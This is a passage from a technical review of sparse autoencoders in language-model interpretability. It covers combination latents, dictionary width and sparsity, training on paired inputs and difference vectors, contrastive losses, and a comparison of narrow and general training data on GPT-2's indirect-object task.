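$$w_1 + w_2 = \sqrt{2}\,\cdot\,\frac{w_1 + w_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

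The fraction on the right has length 1, so this latent reproduces the activation with a strength of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. Reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is 29 per cent lower. A penalty that counts active latents falls from two to one. This is a combination latent, meaning one that represents several variable values at once.

Combined coding needs a larger dictionary. If each of two variables has 10 possible values, separate coding needs 20 latents, one per value, and combined coding needs 100, one per pair. A dictionary with 16,384 latents has ample room for 100. It could even hold the 10,000 combinations of four such variables, which would reduce the sum of strengths from 4 to 2, but it could not hold the 100,000 combinations of five.

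A standard encoder can distinguish the pairs. The activation for a pair projects 1.41 onto the direction of that pair's latent, 0.71 onto the direction of a pair that shares one value, and 0 onto the rest. A threshold between 0.71 and 1.41 therefore leaves only the correct latent active.

Consider an interchange intervention on combination latents that is meant to change $A$ but not $B$. The base input has values $A_1$ and $B_1$ and activates the latent for $A_1B_1$, while the source input has values $A_2$ and $B_2$ and activates the latent for $A_2B_2$. Swapping both latents changes $A$ as intended but also changes $B$. The correct result would be $A_2$ with $B_1$, but the latent for that pair is inactive in both runs, so no choice of latents can produce it. If all values are equally likely, the source shares the base's value of $B$ one time in ten. The cause score is then 1.0 and the isolation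 score is 0.1, which gives a disentanglement score of 0.55. Separate latents would score 1.0. DAS could also reach 1.0, because the two variables are still perpendicular in the activation and DAS can rotate to either one.

Till (2024), in *do sparse autoencoders find true features*, made an early version of this argument, adding that using latents for common combinations may leave none for rarer features. Anders and colleagues (2024), in *sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy*, tested the idea on a two-dimensional model whose inputs each contained one of two $x$ features and one of two $y$ features. Their SAEs mostly learned the four pairs. Commenters objected that nothing in the SAE's training data indicated the axes the researchers had in mind, so the pairs were an equally valid description. This is a small example of the ambiguity in the impossibility theorem. The ambiguity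 applies less to a later version of the experiment, in which three-quarters of the inputs contained a single feature. Those SAEs found the single features more often, but still not reliably.

Later work found signs that SAEs trained on real language models combine simpler features into single latents. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained a second SAE on the latent directions of a GPT-2 dictionary to see whether those directions were sums of simpler ones. A latent for Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. Many of the simpler directions resembled latents in smaller dictionaries. The Einstein latent would be useful for finding text about Einstein, but not for changing his country without changing his profession.

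### Why narrow data can make this worse

Whether combination latents are worth having depends on how often the task occurs in the training data. In the ten-by-ten example with $\lambda = 1$, the loss on each task token is 2 with no latents for the task, 1.5 with 20 separate latents, and about 1.16 with 100 pair latents. The last two figures account for the penalty, which lowers the best strength by 0.5, from 1 to 0.5 for a separate latent and from 1.41 to 0.91 for a pair latent. The 80 extra latents together reduce the loss by about 0.34 per task token, or 0.0042 each.

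In the earlier calculation about rare features, a latent survived training only if it saved at least 0.00001 per token. If one token in 1,000 of broad text belongs to the task, each of the 20 separate latents saves 0.000025 per token and survives, but each extra latent saves only 0.0000042 and does not. If one token in 15 belongs to the task, as it might in narrow data, each extra latent saves 0.00028, or 28 times the threshold. The threshold also falls, because fewer other features compete for latents. In this example, the general dictionary learns the separate latents that an experimenter wants, while the narrow dictionary of the same width replaces them with pairs.

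Splitting can continue beyond pairs. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studied the best solutions to the reconstruction-plus-L1 loss, ignoring the limits of any particular encoder. One latent can represent all activations on the same ray (a half-line that starts at the decoder's constant term) because they differ only in strength. If an activation needs two latents and the dictionary has a third to spare, pointing the third straight at the activation lets it replace the other two, with an equally good fit and a smaller penalty. With enough latents, the best dictionary therefore gives every ray its own latent, apart from activations so close to the starting point that they need none. At that extreme, each latent stands for one kind of input, and the dictionary no longer shows what different inputs have in common.

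Narrow data brings a dictionary of fixed width closer to the extreme of one latent per input, because there are fewer distinct activations to cover. The widest medical dictionaries of O'Neill and colleagues had roughly 50 training tokens per latent, against about 16,000 for a Gemma Scope dictionary of the same width. This ratio overstates how close the medical dictionaries came to that extreme, because real activations vary with context even when the variables do not. But in early experiments on GPT-2, two-valued variables were split across many latents, and the SAE that Huang and colleagues trained on entities still performed worse than DAS.

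### Smaller dictionaries, a better L0 and independent variation

Using fewer latents removes the spare capacity that combinations require. In the ten-by-ten example, a dictionary with 20 latents for the task has enough for every value but for only a fifth of the pairs. However, it is hard to choose the width without knowing the variables. Leask and colleagues inserted latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and found that some of them improved reconstruction, which means the smaller dictionaries had missed some information altogether. A dictionary that is too small also blends features that tend to occur together.

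Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, draw the opposite conclusion about width. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70 per cent of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a close match in every larger dictionary. For some features, such as words beginning with "a", recovery worsened as width grew and then improved again. This dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries had the same L0 as the largest ones. The researchers suggest that too low an L0 may be the main cause of splitting.

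Peng and colleagues disagree with Dorrell partly about the loss. An L1 penalty always falls when one latent replaces two, whereas a TopK SAE gains nothing by using fewer than $k$ latents if it can already reconstruct the activation. Peng and colleagues prove that no dictionary can describe the same activations exactly with fewer active latents than the true one, provided that the features occur in every combination and with richly varying strengths. The second condition matters because a pair latent has a fixed direction and cannot reproduce two features whose relative strengths keep changing. However, variables in causal benchmarks are mostly categorical, such as whether a city is in France. If the model represents this with a constant strength, the condition fails and 100 pair latents describe the data exactly. The theorem does not establish how much the strengths vary in a real model,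 which has to be measured.

When L0 is too low, the reconstruction term rewards mixing features. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated artificial activations from 50 correlated features, of which 11 were active on average. SAEs with an L0 of 11 recovered the features. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE mixed them and had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while a dictionary made of the correct features had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. Training with too low an L0 therefore moves an SAE away from the correct features, even if it starts with them. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100, but the researchers estimated that the right value for Gemma-2-2B was around 200, which was also where latents best predicted labelled concepts.

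Raising L0 removes the pressure to use fewer active latents, but the SAE can still learn latents that represent combinations of features. If two latents may be active in the ten-by-ten example, separate and paired coding both reconstruct perfectly, so a TopK loss does not distinguish them. Paired coding has the lower loss again when the same token contains other features that would exceed the limit on active latents, because coding a pair with one latent lets the SAE use another for one of those features. The correct dictionary in the test by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had exactly one latent per feature, so the comparison does not show what happens when a dictionary has thousands more latents than a narrow task has features.

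Researchers can also vary the attributes independently in the training text, for instance by pairing each name with every position in a sentence. This addresses merging that comes from correlation. Dorrell shows that if each feature still covers its full range of strengths when any other is off, no small change to a dictionary of separate latents lowers the loss. Training that starts near such a dictionary could then stay there, even if a dictionary of pairs would have a lower loss. But independence does not remove the advantage of pairs when latents are plentiful. The variables in the ten-by-ten example were already independent, since all 100 pairs were equally common.

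Some attributes cannot vary independently. A city in France is always in Europe, so a France feature is never active without the Europe feature. Dorrell shows that two latents related in this way are stable only if they point in the same direction. The loss falls if the France latent takes over the European component for French cities, which leaves the Europe latent inactive on Paris. Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *A Is for Absorption*, had earlier found this behaviour in real dictionaries, using the first letters of words, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity was not enough to fix it. Newer results from Peng and colleagues are more encouraging. In a hierarchy of places, latents matched labels best at every level in dictionaries with 65,000 or 131,000 latents. However, they measured whether a latent is active on the right texts, and did not test whether swapping a continent latent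 would leave the country unchanged.

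## The view that paired inputs supply the missing information

Training an SAE on single activations leaves out which inputs are related. The data may include a sentence about Paris and the same sentence about Geneva, but nothing in the training indicates that the two cities are in different countries and share a language. Researchers who favour paired training think pairs supply this missing information. If two inputs differ in only one variable, the difference between their activations shows what that variable contributes, even if it is rare in web text and matters little for reconstruction.

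### Four uses of pairs

The simplest way to use paired inputs is to pool both members of every pair and train on them as ordinary activations, with the usual loss. Pooling balances the values of the variable, but shuffling the pairs would not change the latents the SAE learns, so pooling is a form of narrow training.

Alternatively, the SAE can train on difference vectors, where each training example is one activation minus another. The loss can keep its reconstruction and sparsity terms. The choice of pairs matters because different pairs give different vectors.

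A contrastive loss keeps each activation as a separate training example and adds a term that compares activations with one another. This term usually encourages latents to activate with similar strengths on inputs that share a label and with different strengths on inputs that do not.

Researchers can also use pairs only after training, to select latents from a finished dictionary, as they do with learned masks. This leaves the training data and the loss unchanged. General dictionaries already get their cause and isolation scores with such masks, so pairs can improve on those scores only by changing the directions that the dictionary learns during training.

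### Why shared context cancels

Suppose that an activation is a sum of feature directions, as the superposition hypothesis assumes. For two inputs with activations $h$ and $h'$, the difference vector is

$$h' - h = \sum_i (f'_i - f_i)\, w_i$$

Subtracting one input's activations from the other's removes every feature with the same value on both, along with any constant that the model adds to all its activations. In the earlier arithmetic example, the prompt's layout mattered 900 times as much to the loss as the carry. If two prompts have the same layout and only one has a carry, the layout contributes nothing to the difference, so an SAE trained on such differences cannot lower its loss by modelling the layout at the expense of the carry.

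The imbalance can be large in real models. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, measured it in a small Qwen model they had fine-tuned on facts about invented authors. They removed the three directions along which background activations varied most from the activations for a chosen group of authors. The background directions had about 329 times as much energy (squared length) as the three strongest directions in what remained. The remainder is not a pure signal about the chosen authors, but the ratio was far larger than with a random split of the same data.

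### Separating the attributes of cities

Let $s$ be everything in an activation that comes from the sentence and not from the city. In an idealised model, the activation for Paris is $s + w_{\text{France}} + w_{\text{French}} + w_{\text{Europe}}$. Replacing Paris with three other cities gives these differences:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Geneva:}\quad & w_{\text{Switzerland}} - w_{\text{France}}\\
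\text{Berlin:}\quad & (w_{\text{Germany}} - w_{\text{France}}) + (w_{\text{German}} - w_{\text{French}})\\
\text{Tokyo:}\quad & (w_{\text{Japan}} - w_{\text{France}}) + (w_{\text{Japanese}} - w_{\text{French}}) + (w_{\text{Asia}} - w_{\text{Europe}})
\end{aligned}
$$

We cannot tell from the Berlin difference alone how much comes from the country and how much from the language. A pair that differs only in language can separate the two. Geneva and Zurich are both in Switzerland, but the main language is French in Geneva and German in Zurich, so subtracting Geneva from Zurich gives $w_{\text{German}} - w_{\text{French}}$. Subtracting this from the Berlin difference leaves $w_{\text{Germany}} - w_{\text{France}}$.

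A researcher who knows the attributes can do this arithmetic by hand, but an SAE has to find the same directions from sparsity alone. To simplify, suppose that every change of country lies along one direction $u$, every change of language along $v$ and every change of continent along $t$. The training data contain five kinds of pair in equal numbers, and the SAE has exactly three latents, whose strengths may be negative. It could learn $u$, $v$ and $t$, or it could replace $u$ with a combination latent along $u + v$. Both dictionaries reconstruct every difference perfectly, but they need different numbers of active latents:

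| What changes | Example | Separate latents | With the combination latent, changes of fixed size | With the combination latent, changes of varying size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Paris, Geneva | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Country and language | Paris, Berlin | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Country, language and continent | Paris, Tokyo | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Language | Geneva, Zurich | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Continent | Moscow, Vladivostok | 1 | 1 | 1 |
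| Total | | 8 | 7 | 9 |

If the changes always have the same size, the combination latent represents the Berlin pair by itself, so the wrong dictionary is sparser. If the sizes vary independently, country and language change in different proportions from pair to pair, and the SAE needs another latent to correct the combination. The separate latents are then the sparsest choice.

The pairs need to vary in which features they change, as well as in the size of the changes. Replacing Paris with Geneva, Berlin or Tokyo always changes the country. If these are the only three kinds of pair, a dictionary with a language latent along $v + \beta u$ needs no more active latents than one with a language latent along $v$, whatever the value of $\beta$, so sparsity does not push the SAE to keep country out of its language latent. Width also matters. With five latents and changes of fixed size, the sparsest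 dictionary has one latent for each kind of pair, so combination latents return as they do in training on single activations.

### Dependent attributes and activations that do not add up

Some attributes always vary together. Japanese is the main language of Japan's cities and of no large city elsewhere, so no pair of cities separates $w_{\text{Japan}}$ from $w_{\text{Japanese}}$. Continent can vary while country stays fixed, as it does between Moscow and Vladivostok, but only in the few countries that span two continents. If the training pairs leave those countries out, every change of continent is also a change of country, and a continent latent can include any amount of the country component without making the dictionary less sparse.

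Cancellation also requires the activation to be a plain sum. If the model has an extra component for French-speaking Switzerland, the Geneva difference contains that component as well as the change of country. A pair of German-speaking cities, one in Germany and one in Switzerland, would give a different vector, though the change is nominally of the same kind.

Rescaling causes a similar problem. Language models normalise activations before each layer processes them, so a change in one component alters the scale of all the others. If the shared context has a length of 10 after normalisation and its scale differs by 2 per cent between the two inputs, a context component of length 0.2 remains after the subtraction, which is twice the length of the carry in the earlier example.

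Even in an additive model, changing the city changes its name and everything else the model represents about it, along with its country, language and continent. With many different cities, each of these other changes is rare, so a small dictionary is unlikely to represent them.

### What pairs make identifiable

A method is identifiable if enough data would lead it to the true factors, apart from harmless differences such as order and scale. The impossibility theorem ruled this out when the only assumptions are that the factors are independent and have a density. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) proved in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* that pairs of images can make the factors identifiable.

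In their set-up, the two images of a pair share some factors, such as shape and colour, and differ in $k$ others. The learner knows $k$ but not which factors changed. They prove that any model that follows the same rules and reproduces the distribution of pairs exactly must recover the true factors, though their order may differ and each may be rescaled, possibly unevenly.

In the earlier example of two rotated factors, a pair that differs in only one true factor differs in both rotated factors, which breaks the rule that $k = 1$.

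The theorem assumes that the factors are independent and continuous, and that a smooth, reversible function turns them into images. It also assumes that, for every factor, there is some chance that it is the only factor two randomly drawn pairs both hold fixed. City attributes violate the independence assumption because country determines continent.

Locatello and colleagues also built a practical method that estimates which factors changed by encoding both images and measuring how far apart they are on each coordinate. It treats a coordinate as shared if its distance is below the midpoint between the smallest and largest distances, and it averages the shared coordinates before reconstructing the images. On five image datasets, 6,000 models trained on pairs separated the factors better than 9,000 models trained on single images. The method worked best when few factors changed. The researchers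 could also identify good models without labels by their reconstruction loss on pairs, which had not been possible for single images.

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, brought a related guarantee to language models. Their sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) trains on difference vectors $\delta = h' - h$:

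$$\min_{r,\,q}\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \delta - q(r(\delta)) \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert r(\delta) \rVert_1 \le \beta$$

Here $r$ is the encoder and $q$ is the decoder. Neither contains a ReLU, so latents can have negative strengths, and one latent can represent both a change from English to French and the reverse. Sparsity comes from a limit $\beta$ on the average sum of absolute strengths rather than the usual penalty.

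Joshi and colleagues prove that the latents match the true changes, up to order and scale, under four assumptions:

1. The activation is a linear function of the concepts behind the text.
2. The directions of the concepts that change within pairs are linearly independent, so there are no more of these concepts than activation dimensions.
3. The changes in the data span every combination of those concepts.
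4. The pairs that hold any one concept fixed must, between them, change all the others, and the sizes of the changes must follow a continuous distribution.

The variety condition in the fourth assumption has a compact form. Let $V$ be the set of concepts that change in at least some pairs, and let $S$ be the set that changes in one particular pair. For every concept $k$ in $V$,

$$\bigcup_{S:\,k \notin S} S = V \setminus \{k\}$$

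The five kinds of city pair in the table satisfy this condition, but the three pairs that start from Paris do not. Concepts may be correlated as long as there are exceptions. The proof first shows that reconstruction alone recovers the space of changes, though each latent may still mix all the concepts. It then shows that, under the fourth assumption, any such mixture increases the average number of active latents, so the sparsity limit rules it out.

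The second assumption gives paired training an advantage over training on single activations, because the concepts that stay fixed within a pair cancel and only the rest have to fit within the activation's dimensions. This advantage disappears if the paired inputs differ in too many concepts. Joshi and colleagues suggest that researchers could pair random sentences from Wikipedia, but two such sentences differ in almost everything. Across a large dataset, nearly every concept the model represents would change in some pair, and under superposition the model represents more concepts than the activation has dimensions.

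The guarantee also may not cover categorical variables. If the model represents "in France" with a constant strength, changes come in a few fixed sizes, and Joshi and colleagues note that such distributions violate the fourth assumption. The proof also relies on limiting the number of active latents and assumes that the SSAE has exactly as many latents as there are changing concepts. In practice, the researchers limit the sum of the latents' strengths instead, and they do not know the number of concepts in real text.

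### Difference vectors in language models

Joshi and colleagues tested SSAEs on final-layer activations from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. Some datasets consisted of 100 to 200 pairs of words, such as an English word and its French translation. Others used longer prompts that differ in truthfulness, in sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or in whether the model refuses a request. The main measure was the mean correlation coefficient, where a score of 1 means perfect recovery. It matches each labelled concept to a different latent, choosing the matches that give the highest correlations, and averages those correlations.

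| Concepts that change | SSAE, Gemma | General SAE, Gemma | SSAE, Pythia | General SAE, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| English to French or German | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

The large gain on Gemma came from the pairs with two correlated kinds of language change, where the theory predicts paired training should help most. On Pythia, the same test showed almost no advantage over the general SAE. A linear classifier trained on labels did much better than either method on Gemma's sycophancy and refusal pairs, scoring 1.00 and 0.90.

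The gains in this comparison may also not all come from the pairs, because the SSAE has signed strengths and a sparsity constraint as well as difference vectors, while the ordinary SAEs have non-negative strengths. In a separate test of width, SSAEs scored 0.99 on the word pairs when they had as many latents as changing concepts, and between 0.70 and 0.76 when they had more. The extra latents improved steering despite the lower correlation.

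To test steering, the researchers added a latent's direction to one activation in a pair and measured how closely the result pointed towards the other. English-to-French directions learned from words for occupations also worked on words for household objects, where directions from ordinary SAEs did no better than simple baselines. In generated text, the SSAE's gender direction produced female pronouns at a lower steering strength than Gemma Scope's. These tests are closer to a cause score than to an isolation score. None of them swaps one attribute and checks the model's answers about the others, which is needed to support the claim about separation.

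### General dictionaries misread difference vectors

Passing difference vectors through an existing general dictionary would take less compute than training a new one. In an early study, *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) explain why this fails. They averaged the activation differences over 340 pairs of prompts about corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. The activations came from layer 14 of an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, and the dictionary came from Gemma Scope.

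The averaged difference was much shorter than a normal activation, so the encoder's constant term $b_E$ accounted for most of the latents' activation. The most active latent had a strength of 95.04 on the corrigibility vector and 89.06 on a vector of zeros. The second most active had strengths of 36.34 and 35.94.

Lengthening the vector does not solve this. Ordinary activations contain a default component for every prompt, and the encoder's constants compensate for it. For example, the most active latent has a constant of 86.20 because activations are normally strongly negative along its direction. Subtraction removes the default component, but the encoder still adds the constants.

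Another error occurs because a ReLU cannot output negative values. Of the latents that were active on either kind of prompt, 51.2 per cent were more active on the prompts without the corrigible answer. Their values in the difference should be negative, but the ReLU sets them to zero. A decrease in one latent can also look like an increase in another that points in roughly the opposite direction. Mayne and colleagues found a latent that seemed important in the corrigibility vector although it was rarely active on either set of prompts.

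Their suggested remedy is to encode both activations first and subtract the strengths afterwards. The order matters because of the ReLU:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(W_E h' + b_E) - \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E h + b_E) \;\neq\; \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_E(h'-h) + b_E\big)$$

Interchange interventions on latents avoid this problem because they already encode the two inputs separately. An SAE trained on differences avoids the mismatch by learning its constants from differences. It still needs either signed strengths, as in the SSAE, or training data that include every pair in both orders, which lets an ordinary SAE learn one latent for each direction of change.

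### Contrastive losses

Evidence on contrastive losses is mixed, partly because researchers have used them for different purposes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) wanted to find which of GPT-2's 144 attention heads take part in a task. Attention heads move information between tokens. In one task, the model has to choose the right name to complete a sentence about two people. The matching negative prompt adds a third name, so neither original name is clearly correct.

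They pooled five positive and five negative prompts and trained an SAE with 200 latents on the heads' outputs. For each head, they recorded the most active latent on every prompt and counted those that appeared only on positive prompts. They predicted that heads with high counts belonged to the task's circuit, the set of components that performs it. On the names task, ranking the heads by this count scored 0.85, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with a circuit that other researchers had found by hand.

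O'Neill and Bui then added a contrastive term that penalised similarity between positive and negative prompts at the same head, and dissimilarity between prompts of the same kind. They ran ten trials at each of several strengths, and the predictions became worse. A plausible reason is that the term applies to every head. Many heads do the same thing on both kinds of prompt, and forcing their latents apart makes them look like part of the circuit.

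A simpler method, taking the average difference between positive and negative outputs without an SAE, was less accurate than their pooled SAE with ten prompts. With around 500 prompts, it scored roughly 0.80 to 0.85 on the names task and on a task about ordering years, close to the SAE's scores. On a third task, about computer code, it became less accurate as prompts were added. The SAE may therefore help when examples are scarce, but much of the signal is already in the differences.

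Zehavi and colleagues had better results with a contrastive loss designed for unlearning, which means making a model stop revealing chosen information. Their method, SCALPEL, treats all passages about one invented author as positives, including paraphrases and translations into other languages and back. Passages about authors the model should remember, together with Wikipedia text, serve as negatives. For an activation $i$, the contrastive term is

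$$\ell(i) = -\log \frac{A_i^+}{A_i^+ + A_i^-}$$

where $A_i^+$ adds up a measure of similarity between its latent strengths and those of its positives, and $A_i^-$ does the same for its negatives. The full method also splits the latents into a common block and a target block. The common block captures what authors and background share, and only latents in the target block are eligible for removal. Zehavi and colleagues took the idea of splitting from Yoann Poupart's 2024 work on a chess-playing network.

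Each latent's score was its average strength on the target author's text divided by its average strength on background text. The five best latents per author averaged 1.9 for an ordinary SAE, 4.0 with the contrastive term, and 24.5 with both the contrastive term and the split. The loss rewards something close to this measure, so the rise is unsurprising. The unlearning results are a more independent test. On three small models, removing SCALPEL's latents suppressed the chosen authors with less damage to other abilities than removing an ordinary SAE's latents. The results were competitive with those of methods that change the model's weights.

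SCALPEL's pairs are not counterfactual, however, because its positives keep the author fixed and vary the wording. The loss therefore rewards latents that stay constant across everything known about a person. A latent that combines an author's birthplace, genre and prizes suits unlearning very well, but it would be a combination latent in a test of birthplace alone. The loss could in principle use "same birthplace, different author" as its positives, but the published experiments do not test that.

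### The same pairs with other signals

In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) ask what to extract from a pair of inputs. They construct a single feature for a concept chosen in advance, instead of a dictionary. They distinguish two kinds of contrast. A pairwise contrast uses examples from two classes and swaps each for the other, such as "he" for "she" and "she" for "he". A one-sided contrast uses examples from one class only and replaces each with any alternative. With $K$ classes, there are $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise features but only $K$ one-sided ones, so 50 countries give 1,225 pairwise features or 50 one-sided ones.

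For each contrast, the study compared differences in activations with differences in gradients, which measure how the model's prediction error would respond to small changes in its activations or weights. It covered ten language models and 15 tasks, including ones about the country, continent and language of cities. Activation differences were best at detecting a concept, and gradient differences were best at changing the model's behaviour. Pretrained SAEs were far worse than the gradient methods at changing behaviour.

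This may be partly because the activations for "he" and "she" differ only once the word is in the input, whereas an intervention has to act before the model chooses the word. This is less of a problem for city pairs, because the city's name comes before the question about it. The result still weakens the case for difference vectors, since a clean contrast in the inputs can yield a direction that marks a concept without controlling it. DAS avoids this particular problem by training on the outcomes of interventions.

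Drechsel and Herbold also replaced the plain average of the differences with a small trained encoder and decoder. This consistently worsened detection and did not consistently improve interventions. If every pair changes the same single concept, an average may be enough. A dictionary is more useful when pairs change several concepts in unknown combinations.

### Whether choosing pairs is already supervision

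There is a good case that pairing inputs is a form of supervision. To pair Paris with Geneva because they share a language, a researcher must know the language of both cities. The choice of pairs also determines what the dictionary can find, because any variable that never changes within a pair disappears from the differences. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) classifies matched pairs as weak supervision, alongside partial labels and rankings. In the circuit study, O'Neill and Bui tried five kinds of negative prompt for the task about ordering years. Prompts with an impossible end date worked best, and unrelated sentences did considerably worse. Designing the best negatives required a good idea of what would switch the computation off.

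The opposite answer is that pairs need no labels. In the proofs of Locatello and colleagues and Joshi and colleagues, the learner is never told which factors changed. Two nearby frames of a video form a natural pair because most of the scene stays the same, and nobody has to label what moved. Successive drafts of a document might serve as pairs for text. Incorrect labels can even be worse than none. When Locatello and colleagues gave an older method a label for one changed factor in each pair, though others had also changed, its results got worse.

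Each answer is right about a different kind of pair. Natural pairs contain little supervision, but a particular variable may never change in them without the others changing too. Pairs built around a named variable ensure that it does, but building them takes much of the same knowledge that a supervised search needs. A dictionary trained on such pairs should therefore be compared with baselines that use the same pairs, namely the average difference and DAS. Beating a general dictionary is a weaker result, since the general dictionary was trained without that knowledge.

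## Indirect objects in GPT-2: narrow against general training data

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) make the most direct comparison of narrow and general training data in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They trained SAEs on the same parts of GPT-2 using either task prompts or web pages, and tested how well each SAE could change a single attribute of a prompt. In a first version, posted under the same title in May 2024, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) covered only basic SAEs and found that narrow dictionaries fell short of supervised ones. The 2025 version added newer types of SAE, some of which nearly closed the gap.

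### The task and its three attributes

GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, and John, whose name occurs twice, is the subject. O'Neill and Bui used this task to look for circuits. Makelov and colleagues describe each prompt with three attributes: the name of the indirect object (IO), the name of the subject (S), and the order in which the two names first appear (Pos). With 216 names, there are about 93,000 combinations.

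The attributes vary almost independently, since the only restriction is that the two names differ. This makes the task cleaner than the city prompts, because nothing in the data prevents a method from changing one attribute without changing the other two.

The choice of attributes follows earlier work that traced the circuit by hand. Some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice. The S-inhibition heads then pass on the repeated name and its position. This steers the name mover heads away from John, so they copy the remaining name to the output. Makelov and colleagues studied 26 heads, whose activations have 64 numbers each. They intervened on groups of heads with the same role, because changing a single head has little effect and other heads can make up for it.

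The expected effect of an edit depends on the group of heads. Changing the IO name in the outputs of the name movers should change the model's answer. Changing the order in the outputs of the S-inhibition heads should steer the name movers away from the wrong name and so make "John" a more likely answer.

The main measure is the logit difference, the log-probability of the correct name minus that of the subject's name. It averages about 3.3 on these prompts, so the correct name is typically about 27 times as likely as the subject's.

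### A dictionary built from averages

The standard of comparison is a supervised dictionary with one direction for each value of each attribute. The direction for an indirect object called $x$ is the average activation on prompts with that indirect object, minus the average over all prompts:

$$u_{\text{IO}=x} = \mathbb{E}[a(p) \mid \text{IO}(p) = x] - \mathbb{E}[a(p)]$$

Here $a(p)$ is the activation of one head on prompt $p$. The directions for subject names and for order have the same form, and adding up the three that apply to a prompt gives the reconstruction:

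$$\hat a(p) = \mathbb{E}[a] + u_{\text{IO}=\text{IO}(p)} + u_{\text{S}=\text{S}(p)} + u_{\text{Pos}=\text{Pos}(p)}$$

To change the indirect object from Mary to Mike, one subtracts Mary's direction and adds Mike's. Suppose a head's activation had only two numbers and averaged (1, 1) over all prompts, (3, 1) over prompts with Mary and (1, 4) over prompts with Mike. Subtracting the overall average gives (2, 0) as Mary's direction and (0, 3) as Mike's. If the activation on one Mary prompt is (3.2, 0.5), the edited activation is (1.2, 3.5). The edit leaves unchanged the prompt's deviation from its name's average, (0.2, −0.5), which should contain whatever the head represents about John and the order of the names.

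Averaging separates the attributes only because they are independent. Prompts with Mary as the indirect object include every other name as the subject, in both orders, so the effects of subject and order average out. An average over French cities would still mix in the effects of Europe and the French language, because those attributes depend on the country. For dependent attributes, Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting all the directions together by least squares.

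They compare each edit with an interchange intervention, which copies in the whole activation from the counterfactual prompt, the same sentence with Mike in place of Mary. Edit accuracy is the share of prompts on which the edit and the intervention lead to the same next token. In the 2024 version, supervised edits always agreed with the intervention on more than 80 per cent of prompts. Edits of the subject's name were uninformative because making no edit often agreed almost as well, so the useful results are those for IO and Pos.

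The supervised dictionary is also evidence about how GPT-2 represents the sentence. If GPT-2 used unrelated directions for "Mary in first place" and "Mary in second place", no dictionary could edit name and order separately. Makelov and colleagues checked this by fitting a separate direction for every pairing of a name with an order. The simpler dictionary explained at least 91 per cent of the variance in the resulting reconstructions for every class of head. Using the first, second and third names in the sentence as the attributes instead gave poor reconstructions. The supervised dictionary's three attributes are therefore close to how the model organises the information, and an SAE's failure to separate them cannot be explained by the model's representation.

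### Two training sets

The narrow dictionaries, or task SAEs, were trained on the heads' activations on 20,000 task prompts. The general ones were trained on 250 million activations from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages used in place of GPT-2's training data. Both kinds initially used the basic ReLU form with an L1 penalty, called vanilla.

The task and general SAEs differed in width and tuning as well as training text. Task SAEs in the main experiments had 1,024 latents and general ones had 8,192, of which 20 to 90 per cent were dead or almost never active. Makelov and colleagues chose the penalty and stopping point of each task SAE partly by how well its reconstructions preserved performance on the task, but they tuned the general SAEs on web text. A gap between the two kinds could therefore come partly from width or tuning.

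### Sufficiency and necessity

Two tests examine the reconstruction as a whole, before anyone selects latents. The sufficiency test replaces the activations in a group of heads with their reconstructions and measures how much of the logit difference remains:

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{logit difference after } a \leftarrow \hat a]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{logit difference without intervention}]}$$

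A reconstruction could pass this test while leaving useful information in the error. The necessity test therefore removes the reconstruction and keeps the error:

$$a(p) \leftarrow \mathbb{E}[a] + \big(a(p) - \hat a(p)\big)$$

If the error contains nothing useful, this should hurt the model as much as replacing every activation with the average, which erases the names and their order but keeps what all the prompts share. Let $D$ be the normal logit difference, $D_{\text{mean}}$ its value after replacement with the average, and $D_{\text{err}}$ its value when only the error remains. The score is

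$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{|D_{\text{err}} - D_{\text{mean}}|}{|D - D_{\text{mean}}|}$$

For example, if $D$ is 3.3, $D_{\text{mean}}$ is 0.3 and $D_{\text{err}}$ is 0.9, the necessity score is $1 - 0.6/3.0 = 0.8$.

Vanilla task SAEs did well on both tests, while vanilla OpenWebText SAEs did not. At most locations, task SAE reconstructions with fewer than 25 active latents preserved more than 80 per cent of the logit difference, relative to replacing the activations with their average. Makelov and colleagues attribute the gap to the task SAEs' training data, which matched the test more closely.

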